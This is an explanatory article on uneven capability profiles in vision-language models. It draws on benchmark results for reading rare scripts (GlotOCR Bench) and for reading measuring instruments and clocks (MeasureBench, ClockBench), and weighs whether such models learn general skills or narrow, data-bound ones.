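# Uneven capability profiles in vision-language models

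## What an uneven capability profile is

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model (VLM) from Google, correctly read 80.2% of photographed digital displays but 31.5% of photographed dials. A VLM takes images and text as input and answers in text. These results come from *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), in which the FlagEval team at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, compared how well 18 VLMs read measuring instruments. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score. The team describes the task as effortless for people.

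Other visual tasks show similar gaps. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) found in *GlotOCR Bench* that models that are good at transcribing Latin script fail on most of the world's other scripts. Such gaps raise the question of whether training produces a general skill, such as reading a scale, or competence on little beyond the cases that the training data covered.

### How a VLM turns an image into an answer

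Most VLMs pass data through three parts in a fixed order. The first, the vision encoder, cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). At that patch size, an image of 640 by 640 pixels gives 1,600 patches. The encoder is usually a transformer, a type of neural network that lets each position draw on all the others, so the vector for one patch also carries information about its surroundings.

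The projector, a small network, then converts these vectors into ones that the language model can use, with the same length as the vectors that stand for words. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the projector also shortens the sequence by compressing each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This would reduce the 1,600 vectors to 400.

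The language model receives the projected vectors together with the words of the question, as one sequence, and writes its answer piece by piece. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, express the whole path for an image $x$ and a question $q$ roughly as follows:

$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\, \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

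Here $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector and $f$ the language model. The term $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the question's word vectors, the square brackets join the two sequences, and $p(a \mid x, q)$ is the probability of the answer $a$.

The language model never receives the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder or the projector has dropped. It is also by far the largest part. In the main system that Lee and colleagues built, the language model learned from text alone and has 743 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the encoder has about 400 million and the projector 50 million.

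### CLIP

Many VLMs take their vision encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, or from one of its successors. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in a shared space.

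Training works on batches. A batch of $N$ image-text pairs allows $N \times N$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. The training raises the similarity between the two vectors in each real pair and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

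The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for text $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. They first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but switched to matching because the model learned far more efficiently that way.

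During training, a detail of an image affects CLIP's objective only if it helps distinguish the image's caption from the thousands of others in the batch. The encoder is therefore trained well on whatever captions mention. To classify images without further training, a user gives CLIP the names of the candidate classes, and CLIP selects the name whose vector is closest to the image's vector.

The method is still in use. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2, a later encoder of the same general type. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the objective used to pretrain the encoder of its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, as CLIP-style.

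### The stages of training

Once developers have an encoder and a language model, they usually train the combined system in stages. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the common recipe.

**Image-caption pretraining** starts by training only the projector, mostly on images with captions, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Many developers then train all parts on a broader mixture of documents, questions and plain text. For Qwen3-VL, the projector-only phase used about 67 billion tokens (units of text or image input), and the later phases, which trained all parts, used about 2.1 trillion. *GroundingPI* (2026) describes a recent model for locating objects in images that was trained in the same order.

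**Instruction tuning** trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to do what a user asks instead of just describing the picture.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Lee and colleagues rendered 16,384 mathematics problems as images and rewarded correct final answers. The text prompt did not contain the problem, so the model could earn the full reward only by reading the image. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check became a major stage of language-model training in 2025.

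Some developers now introduce images early in the training of the language model itself. The ZAYA1-VL report calls this native multimodal pretraining and notes that it needs much more image-text data and can make early training unstable. Under either approach, the model learns from examples that somebody collected or generated, and it gets no direct practice with a category that is absent from every stage.

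### Categories, coverage and the profile

A category is one kind of case within a task, such as one script in text reading or one instrument type in gauge reading. Its coverage is the amount of training data for it. Coverage is very uneven because a few things appear in images all the time and most appear rarely. The many categories that are rare in the training data form the long tail.

Developers can increase or reduce how much of a subject the training data covers. The Qwen3-VL report says that real-world entities follow a long-tailed distribution, and that its team included obscure entities but sampled prominent ones more heavily. For text reading, the team generated about 30 million synthetic samples while adding 29 languages. Where coverage runs out, users depend on generalisation, which means success on cases unlike those in the training data.

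For a task with $K$ categories, a model's capability profile is the vector

$$a = (a_1, \ldots, a_K)$$

where $a_k$ is the share of questions in category $k$ that the model answers correctly. Two invented models illustrate how much the vector can hold that its mean does not:

| | Digital display | Ruler | Pressure gauge | Clock | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 68% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
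| Model B | 98% | 95% | 62% | 25% | 70% |

Someone who needs a model to read clocks would get 70 correct answers out of 100 from Model A and 25 from Model B, even though the two would tie in a ranking by mean score.

The popular word for a profile like Model B's is "jagged". It goes back to September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and seemingly similar tasks that it cannot do. The paper reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more work than those without it on tasks inside the frontier, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a business case outside it. The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Karpathy's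 July 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence*. One of his examples was that models of the time could identify thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. O'Toole (*Phrase*, 2026) thinks the consultant study probably inspired Karpathy's phrase. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, pointed it out in reply to the post, and Karpathy conceded that he may have come across it.

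### When unevenness is a finding

No real profile is perfectly flat, so a difference between two entries needs some checking before it means anything.

Uneven scores can arise by chance. With 100 questions in a category and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the differences within Model A's row would be noise. The 49-point gap between digital displays and dials is too large to be explained by chance. BAAI's real-world set has 96 digital displays and 711 dials, so the standard error of that gap is between 4 and 5 points.

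Guessing and background knowledge also distort a profile. Lee and colleagues ran each test a second time without the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, their system scored 56.7% in both accounting and art with the images. Without them, it scored 36.7% in accounting and 63.3% in art, so the images helped only in accounting. Each subject has only around 30 questions, so the figures are imprecise, but the example is a reason not to assume that every correct answer depended on seeing the image.

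Difficulty is the hardest factor to account for, because some categories may be harder than others for people too, and a model that fails where people fail is not surprising. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with human volunteers on photographs of pet breeds and found that the breeds hardest for CLIP tended to be hard for people as well. They suspected the cause was mislabelled and untypical images, which would be hard for both people and models.

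Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, build this point into their definition. They restate each of a model's scores relative to people:

$$z_k = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average human score on task $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of human scores. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3 in either direction, and take the standard deviation of the $z_k$ as a "jaggedness index". A model that trails people by the same margin everywhere scores 0 and counts as smooth. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on abstract visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro came out at 0.91. With only two tasks, this illustrates the method and is no measurement of the models.

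The formula requires human scores for every category, which many visual benchmarks do not report. Without them, evaluators can compare a model's results on categories that people find about equally easy or can solve with one procedure. To read a pressure gauge, an ammeter or a speedometer, a person finds the pointer and the marks on either side of it, then estimates the pointer's position between them. Anyone who can do this on one instrument can do it on the others. A model that reads speedometers but fails on ammeters therefore has a weakness that human difficulty does not explain.

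By this standard, difficulty with dials is better evidence of an uneven profile than difficulty with some scripts. People also learn to read different scripts separately. Someone who reads only English cannot read Khmer, and nobody reads all 158 scripts in GlotOCR Bench. The comparison between digital displays and dials is an intermediate case, since people find both easy but reading a dial takes an extra step of estimation.

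### One general skill or many local ones

Two hypotheses could explain an uneven profile. The general-skill hypothesis is that the model has learned one procedure for the task, which works less well on cases that are blurred, cluttered or intricate. The local-skills hypothesis is that the model has learned many separate skills, each tied to a part of its training data, so it performs better on the cases that data covers well.

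In simplified form, accuracy depends on $s - d_k$ under the general-skill hypothesis and mainly on $c_k$ under the local-skills hypothesis, where $s$ is the strength of the model's skill, $d_k$ is the difficulty of category $k$ and $c_k$ is its coverage.

Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's ability at one skill can often predict their ability at similar skills, but that this does not hold for current AI.

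The hypotheses' predictions differ most for a held-out category, one absent from the training data. If the skill is general, a model trained on every dial except ammeters should read ammeters about as well as other dials of equal difficulty. If the skills are local, its accuracy on ammeters should drop steeply, and its wrong answers should resemble readings from a familiar instrument. In that case, extra training on one weak category should also improve accuracy there but do little for similar categories.

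An early case of this kind appears in the CLIP paper. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which was common in its training data, but reached only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A simple statistical classifier did better using only the raw pixels, so the digits were not inherently hard. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in the training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve deep learning's poor generalisation and is instead an attempt to make the training set so broad that nothing falls outside it. The result favours local skills, though not in their purest form, since guessing among ten digits would give only 10% and a good deal must therefore have carried over from other material.

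Lee and colleagues provide a more recent but less clear case. They trained their projector only on single images. Giving the system access to the images raised its accuracy by about 9 points on six single-image tasks, but by only 1.8 points on eight tasks that require comparing several images. The local-skills hypothesis predicts this difference. However, 44.5% of the responses to multi-image questions contained no usable answer, so the smaller gain may reflect a failure to produce answers rather than a lack of skill at comparing images.

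Models that do well in one category tend to do well in others, but this common argument for a general skill is weaker than it seems. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports scores for 27 models in six categories, and all 15 correlations between pairs of categories were positive, with a median of 0.85. These correlations reflect how the models rank against each other, so they could be just as high if every model scored about 90% in one category and 20% in another. A developer with more data and computing power is also likely to improve coverage in many categories at once, which would produce the same correlations even if each skill were specific to one category.

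An intermediate position is that a skill may extend some distance beyond the training data and then fade. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) formalises this idea as error that grows in the gaps between known points. The dispute is then about how far from its training examples a model still succeeds, and whether that distance is similar to a person's.

Ordinary benchmark results rarely show whether a low score comes from poor training coverage or from difficulty, because poorly covered categories also tend to be difficult. Rare measuring instruments often have crowded or unusual scales, and a script with little text online may also have intricate characters. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons where coverage varies but difficulty stays about the same, or from experiments that add or remove the training data for a single category and then measure the rest of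 the profile.

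## Reading text: a few scripts work and most do not

Reading printed text, known as optical character recognition (OCR), allows comparisons of this kind because many models can transcribe the same images and each script is a natural category. The broadest OCR test is GlotOCR Bench, which Kargaran and colleagues released in April 2026. It covers 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Most other benchmarks concentrate on Latin, Chinese and a few other scripts.

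### How GlotOCR Bench measures reading

The benchmark contains 16,375 samples of real text, mostly sentences. Latin has 4,000, Arabic, Cyrillic, Chinese characters and Devanagari (the script of Hindi) have 400 each, and every other script has at most 100. For scripts with little digital text, the team used single words or converted text from another writing system.

A font listed as supporting a script can still fail to render some of its characters. The team therefore kept only fonts that rendered every character in a sentence, picked one at random, and checked ten images per script by eye. Each sentence has a clean version on a white background and a degraded version that imitates an old, badly scanned page, with faded ink, warped lines and compression noise.

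The test covered fourteen systems. Twelve have open weights, and most of those are VLMs built for documents. The other two are Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The only instruction was to transcribe the text.

The character error rate (CER) compares the output with the correct text:

$$\mathrm{CER} = \min\left(1, \frac{S + D + I}{N}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of characters that the model replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the length of the correct text without spaces. The main measure, Acc@5, is the share of sentences with a CER of 5% or less. A line of 40 characters passes with two wrong characters (5%) but fails with three (7.5%). In a text shorter than 20 characters, a single mistake means failure, so the measure is stricter for scripts that the benchmark represents with single words. The team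 also scored each output reversed, in lower case and without combining marks such as accents, and kept the best result, which makes the scoring more lenient.

### Results by tier

Kargaran and colleagues sorted the scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. The top tier contains only Latin. The middle tier has nine scripts: Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Chinese characters, Japanese, Korean, Greek, Hebrew and Thai. The other 148 form the low tier. Each tier's score is the unweighted average over its scripts. In the table below, the last column counts the scripts in which a system reached an Acc@5 of at least 50%.

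| System | Latin | 9 mid-tier scripts | 148 low-tier scripts | Scripts at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% | 22 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% | 23 |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% | 9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 79.8% | 48.6% | 2.0% | 9 |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 4 |

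The low tier is not a collection of curiosities. It includes Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use.

A model's accuracy on Latin script is a poor guide to its accuracy on other scripts. GLM-OCR tied with Qwen3-VL-8B on Latin but scored 0% on Hebrew and Thai and 0.2% on Arabic and Devanagari. It scored 92% on Japanese, so it doesn't read all non-Latin scripts poorly.

The number of characters in a script does not explain the pattern either. Japanese mixes three sets of characters, one with thousands of members, yet the fourteen systems did better on it on average than on Latin. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95% on Japanese and 0% on Armenian, which has about 40 letters.

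Results vary by language even within the Latin script. Models often confuse rare letters such as the Icelandic þ with familiar ones such as p. Degraded images lowered scores in every tier. On Latin script, the relative drop was 13.8% for GPT-4.1 and 19.7% for olmOCR-2, another open model.

### Different models fail on different scripts

If difficulty alone determined the results, the same scripts would be hard for every capable model. The per-script scores show otherwise (Acc@5, rounded):

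| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 94% | 90% | 1% | 71% |
| Arabic | 59% | 63% | 21% | 37% |
| Tamil | 99% | 88% | 98% | 7% |
| Gujarati | 98% | 95% | 0% | 13% |
| Armenian | 97% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Tibetan | 19% | 76% | 81% | 12% |
| Odia | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thaana | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and dots.ocr have the same low-tier average, 7.7%, but they read different scripts. Gemini read Odia, a script of eastern India, and failed completely on Thaana, the script of the Maldives, while dots.ocr did the reverse. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 read Tibetan four times as often as Gemini did but could barely read Devanagari, which is far more common online than Tibetan.

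Every system received the same images, so neither letter shapes nor a bad font can explain these reversals. Differences in training data are the natural explanation, and this favours the local-skills hypothesis. The reversals do not show that the models generalise worse than people, who also learn scripts one at a time.

### Answers in the wrong script

A model that cannot read a script tends to write fluent text in one it knows, and rarely leaves the answer blank. In the half of the systems that includes Qwen3-VL-8B, the most common output script was Devanagari for Gujarati images and Arabic for Thaana images.

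To separate such errors from ordinary misreadings, Kargaran and colleagues also measured script accuracy, the share of outputs in the correct script, even if the transcription is wrong. Averaged over systems and scripts, only 12.5% of outputs were in the correct script. Another 68.4% were in a different script, 13.1% consisted of material such as loops of digits or punctuation, and 6.0% were empty. Empty outputs were far more common from dots.ocr, which returned nothing in 42.1% of cases. Someone digitising a book would notice a blank much more easily than a page of plausible text in the wrong alphabet.

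Latin, Arabic and Devanagari accounted for most of the wrong-script outputs. In some cases the systems substituted a script that resembles the original, transcribing Syriac as Arabic, Coptic as Greek, and the extinct Tangut script as Chinese characters. But they also nearly always transcribed Ogham, an early medieval Irish script made of strokes along a line, as Latin, which it does not resemble. Frequency in the training data and visual similarity probably both affect which script the systems substitute.

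Together, the two measures show that a system can answer in the correct script without being able to read the text. GPT-4.1 answered every Khmer and every Ethiopic image in the correct script but transcribed none of them acceptably. Gemini did the same with Thaana. In ten scripts, including Cherokee, Braille and Egyptian hieroglyphs, Gemini usually answered in the correct script but never produced an acceptable transcription. For 103 scripts, no system produced the correct script even once.

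Knowing which script to write is therefore not enough. In a further experiment, the team told GPT-4.1 the language, script and exact set of characters in each image. Accuracy did not change in 125 of 149 scripts, and the average gain was 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on Chinese characters rose by more than 20 points, probably because the list ruled out thousands of candidates. For most rare scripts, the model could not match the shapes to the characters even when given the full list.

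### How much is reading and how much is guessing

A VLM writes its transcription with a language model, which can fill in an unclear word only if its training text contained enough of that language and script. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that current systems rely on language-model pretraining as much as on visual recognition. Their benchmark cannot separate the two, because scripts that are common in online text are usually common in images too.

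Other experiments keep the script fixed and remove the language. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave OCR systems pages of normal English and pages of random letters in the same alphabet. Precision fell from 97.4% to 46.3% for dots.ocr and from 97.8% to 38.0% for HunyuanOCR. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline that recognises characters separately from any language model, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the random letters were legible. Much of the VLMs' accuracy on ordinary English depends on the text being English, but the degree varies by model. For MonkeyOCR-3B, an end-to-end model, precision on random letters was still 80.0%.

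Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they scrambled the characters as heavily as their test allowed, the median error rates of five VLMs rose by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points, while those of two traditional recognisers rose by 2.5 to 6.1. The VLMs may have been "repairing" the text into real words, but Karamolegkou and colleagues note that unfamiliar character sequences could also be harder for the models to read.

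Skill at reading a language in one script does not fully transfer to other scripts either. *KazakhOCR* (2026) tests models on Kazakh in Cyrillic, Latin and Arabic letters. Results were best for Cyrillic, the script of most Kazakh text, with a character error rate of 5.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They were much worse for the other two, even though Latin is the script that VLMs usually read best. Accuracy may therefore depend on how much training a model has had on the particular combination of language and script, and not only on each separately.

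A model that answers in the wrong script can still be using the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each piece of output with and without the image. For three VLMs, the errors that turned Greek letters into Latin ones depended strongly on the image. The models apparently responded to the shapes of the letters and produced Latin lookalikes.

Blocking output in the wrong script increased errors. When the researchers allowed only Greek-compatible output, the median character error rate (CER) rose by 62 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 75 for the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. One likely reason is that the restriction left the smaller model with only 769 tokens from its vocabulary.

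### Is there a sharp threshold?

Averaged over the fourteen systems, Acc@5 falls by 27.6 points from Latin to the middle tier and by another 57.7 points from the middle tier to the low tier. Kargaran and colleagues call this a sharp discontinuity and suggest that performance depends on whether a model's exposure to a script has passed a threshold.

The per-script results partly support them. Gemini's 7.7% across 148 scripts comes entirely from 18 of them, on which it averaged 63%. It scored zero on the other 130. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini scored above 58% on 22 scripts, between 19% and 32% on five, 1% on one and zero on the rest. This is close to the team's summary, repeated in the 2026 conference version, that the best models generalise to fewer than thirty scripts.

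However, Gemini did better on Tamil, Gujarati and Armenian, all in the low tier, than on Arabic, Hebrew or Thai in the middle tier, so the break does not fall between the tiers. Presence on the web is only a rough guide to what a developer put into training. The benchmark does not measure the training data itself, so its results cannot show whether accuracy jumps at some amount of exposure or rises steadily with it. Studies of frequency and accuracy address that question more directly.

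Acc@5 also makes a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a model misreads each character in a 40-character line independently with probability $p$. The chance that the line passes, with at most two errors, is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{40}{k} p^k (1-p)^{40-k}$$

This gives a pass rate of 95% when $p$ is 2%, 68% when it is 5%, 22% when it is 10% and less than 1% when it is 20%. A model that gradually cut its character errors from 20% to 2% would appear to go from failing almost every test to passing almost every one. The cutoff does not fully explain the decline, since Gemini's average CER also rises from 3.0% in the middle tier to 79.0% in the low tier. But these averages also combine scripts it can read with scripts it cannot, and an answer in the wrong script has a CER near 100% no matter how close the model came to recognising the letters.

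Small sample sizes for the rarest scripts are a limited problem. The benchmark has fewer than 100 samples for each of 68 scripts, and only one sample for each of two of them. Leaving out all 68 would raise Gemini's low-tier average only to about 14%. Even a score of zero on 100 samples is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%.

Fonts are a more serious concern because at least half of the low-tier scripts have only one font family in the benchmark, while Latin has 1,907. The team also rendered vertical scripts such as Mongolian horizontally. Some zero scores may therefore reflect an unfamiliar appearance as well as an unfamiliar script.

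Overall, the results show that any given model reads many scripts either very well or very badly. They do not establish that performance jumps once the amount of training data passes a threshold.

### Newer models and real documents

The fourteen systems do not include the largest models of 2026. Newer tests mostly cover more common scripts, but they show that the unevenness extends beyond rendered sentences and small models. *MORE* (2026) uses real documents in 149 languages. On its text-recognition test, dots.ocr scored 97.8 for Latin, 76.2 for Arabic and 73.6 for scripts outside the main groups.

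*All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports F1 scores for two recent frontier models in ten languages. F1 combines how much of the text a system found with how much of its output was correct. On Arabic, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 59.8. On Russian, they scored 67.2 and 63.5, and older models also did comparatively badly. The Russian images are probably hard for all models, while the 28-point gap on Arabic suggests a difference between these two. GPT-5.6 Terra's Arabic score was also below the 72.3 listed for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer model does not necessarily have a more even profile.

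*MUDIDI* (2026) offers some evidence on rare scripts from 30 dictionaries. VLMs did better than conventional OCR systems overall, but error rates were highest for writing systems with little digital presence. Assyrian cuneiform was the hardest. Most digital Assyrian text is in Latin transliteration, so a model could learn a good deal about the language without being trained on cuneiform.

Poor training coverage does not explain every low score. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did well on many European languages but much worse on the Chinese and English subsets. A lack of training data is unlikely to explain the English result.

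Some failures occur while the model is generating text. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, tested dots.ocr on text in 31 scripts and found that it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Rerunning those cases with more randomness cut its average CER from 7.9% to 5.7%, with large improvements for Korean, traditional Chinese and Hebrew. In GlotOCR Bench, dots.ocr scored 76% on Korean, compared with 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Repetition may account for part of that gap, in which case dots.ocr reads Korean better than its score suggests.

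## Reading instruments: digital displays, dials, clocks and rulers

Measuring instruments test for a general skill more directly than scripts do, because people read most of them with a single procedure.

### One procedure for many instruments

Reading a dial means estimating the pointer's position between two marks. If the pointer is at angle $\theta$, and the labelled marks on either side of it have angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the reading is

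$$v = v_1 + \frac{\theta - \theta_1}{\theta_2 - \theta_1}\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

Suppose a pressure gauge runs from 0 to 100 psi (pounds per square inch) over 270 degrees, with a label every 20 psi. The 60 label is then 162 degrees from zero, and the 80 label is at 216 degrees. A pointer at 172.8 degrees has covered 10.8 of the 54 degrees between them, or one fifth, so the pressure is 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 64 psi. In practice, people use the marks between the labels instead of measuring angles. If four short lines divide the gap into five spaces of 4 psi each, the pointer is on the first line after 60.

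Each step can go wrong separately. Starting from the 40 label instead of the 60 gives 44 psi, and placing the pointer one short line too far gives 68. Counting four spaces instead of five gives 65, which is close enough to pass for a correct reading.

Reading a ruler or thermometer requires estimating a position along a straight line. A clock has two or three hands that share a dial but use different scales, since the hour hand moves 30 degrees in an hour and the minute hand moves 6 degrees in a minute. On a digital display, the reader only has to copy the digits.

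### MeasureBench

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* introduces a benchmark called MeasureBench. A team at BAAI released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. The benchmark has 2,442 questions, of which 1,272 are about photographs of 26 types of instrument and 1,170 are about computer-generated images of 16 types. The team sorted the instruments by type of display. Dials have pointers, linear instruments have a straight scale, and digital displays include mechanical counters. Composite instruments combine several designs, such as a water meter with a counter and small dials.

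Annotators recorded a range of acceptable values for each photograph. For one pressure gauge showing 64 psi, any answer from 62 to 66 counts. A fully correct answer also needs the right unit. The results below are for photographs and for models from 2025:

| Model | Digital | Dial | Linear | Composite | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% | 31.5% | 21.9% | 3.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.6% | 23.5% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 22.6% |
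| GPT-5-Mini | 70.8% | 20.8% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 66.7% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.5% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

All 18 models did best on digital displays and worst on composite instruments. The accumulation of errors across an instrument's several parts is enough to explain the low composite scores. A model that reads each of five small dials correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole reading right 33% of the time. At 50% per dial, the figure is 3%.

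The difference between dials and linear scales is less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on dials than on linear scales in photographs, but on synthetic images it scored 18.3% on dials and 40.0% on linear scales. Which type it reads better therefore depends on the instruments and images in the test. Dials also vary widely in difficulty. Speedometers, with one needle and few marks, were relatively easy, while clocks and water meters were hard for every model.

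### Which steps fail

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right unit for 96.2% of the photographs but an acceptable value for only 30.7%. The unit score may overstate how well it reads labels, since a model can often infer the unit from the type of instrument. Even so, it usually recognised the instrument.

Not knowing the procedure is not the main reason models misread instruments. Adding step-by-step reading instructions for each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Worked examples in the prompt did not help either. Six models gained very little from writing out their reasoning before answering, and some got worse. When shown an electricity meter with five dials, three models described the correct method and then misread almost every pointer.

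Some correct answers also came from faulty readings. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the subdivisions on a measuring cylinder but reached the right answer because a second error cancelled the first. On an ammeter showing 20 amperes, GPT-5-Mini switched between several values before answering 20, while GPT-5 answered 26.

Such lucky guesses are one reason to be cautious about GPT-5-Mini's 2.2-point lead over GPT-5. The lead could also be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 1.6 points if the two scores came from independent samples. The Qwen2.5-VL models are a better test of the effect of language model size because their vision encoders are the same size. The versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5%, so a larger language model did not make the readings more accurate.

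The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026) describes an informal experiment that tested only the ability to follow a pointer. The images showed a half-circle of letters and a line pointing at one of them. When the line reached the letters, Claude Opus 4.7 named the right one every time. When the line was three-quarters as long, its accuracy fell to 51%, although the angles, letters and prompt were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94% to 47%, and to 27% with a half-length line. The author wrote the post with an AI model and tested only two models from one company, so the exact figures deserve caution. The large drops still suggest that both models had trouble extending a line to the scale, which people do by eye. Reading a clock usually requires this, because the hour hand is usually too short to reach the numerals.

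The same post distinguishes two further errors. When the hands were similar in length, the models sometimes swapped them and read 3:00 as 12:15. Colouring the hands and naming the colours in the prompt almost eliminated these swaps, but the models still read 7:45 as 8:45. At 7:45, the hour hand is three-quarters of the way from 7 to 8, so it is nearest to the wrong numeral. Some of these errors disappeared when the models were reminded to use the last numeral the hour hand had passed, but the reminder also made both models read 1:15 as 12:15.

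### The 10:10 answer

Many models tend to answer "10:10" when asked to read a clock, whatever time it shows. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73% of clock photographs, GPT-5-Mini for 30%, GPT-5 for 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 12%, although the team had avoided photographs of clocks showing 10:10. In the synthetic images, which showed clocks set to random times, 10:10 should be correct about once in 720 clocks, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer 51% of the time.

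The 10:10 answer probably comes from product photography. Advertisers and shops often show clocks and watches at 10:10 because the hands look attractive in that position, so web images used for training show that time far more often than any other. This is an example of a prior, a bias towards certain answers that the model has before it uses the image. The team found a similar bias with numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which favoured multiples of ten although the correct readings did not cluster there.

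After the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic clocks with evenly distributed times, the model answered 10:10 on 3% of photographs, down from 24%. This fits the proposed explanation but does not prove it, because training that rewards correct readings would reduce any habitual wrong answer. The habit also does not account for all errors, since Llama 4 Scout never answered 10:10 on a photograph but read only 8.2% of dials correctly.

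### ClockBench and newer models

ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, compares how well models and people read clocks. It has 180 clocks, five for each of 36 face designs. Some faces have Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds. On 37 clocks, the hands show an impossible time, and the correct response is to say so.

According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, five people averaged 89.1% on a clock-reading benchmark at its launch, while the best of eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people, one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest, which is what random guessing on a 12-hour dial would give. The models averaged 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals. When they did read a clock correctly, they almost always gave correct answers to follow-up questions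 about adding time or changing time zones.

Scores have since risen considerably. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index report, lists GPT-5.4 High as the top model in March 2026. The model's accuracy is given as 50.1% in the chapter's list of highlights, but as 50.6% in the main text, the chart and the web edition. The correct figure must be 50.6%, which is 91 of 180 clocks, because no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max reached 66.7% in September 2026, compared with a human baseline of 90.7% at the time.

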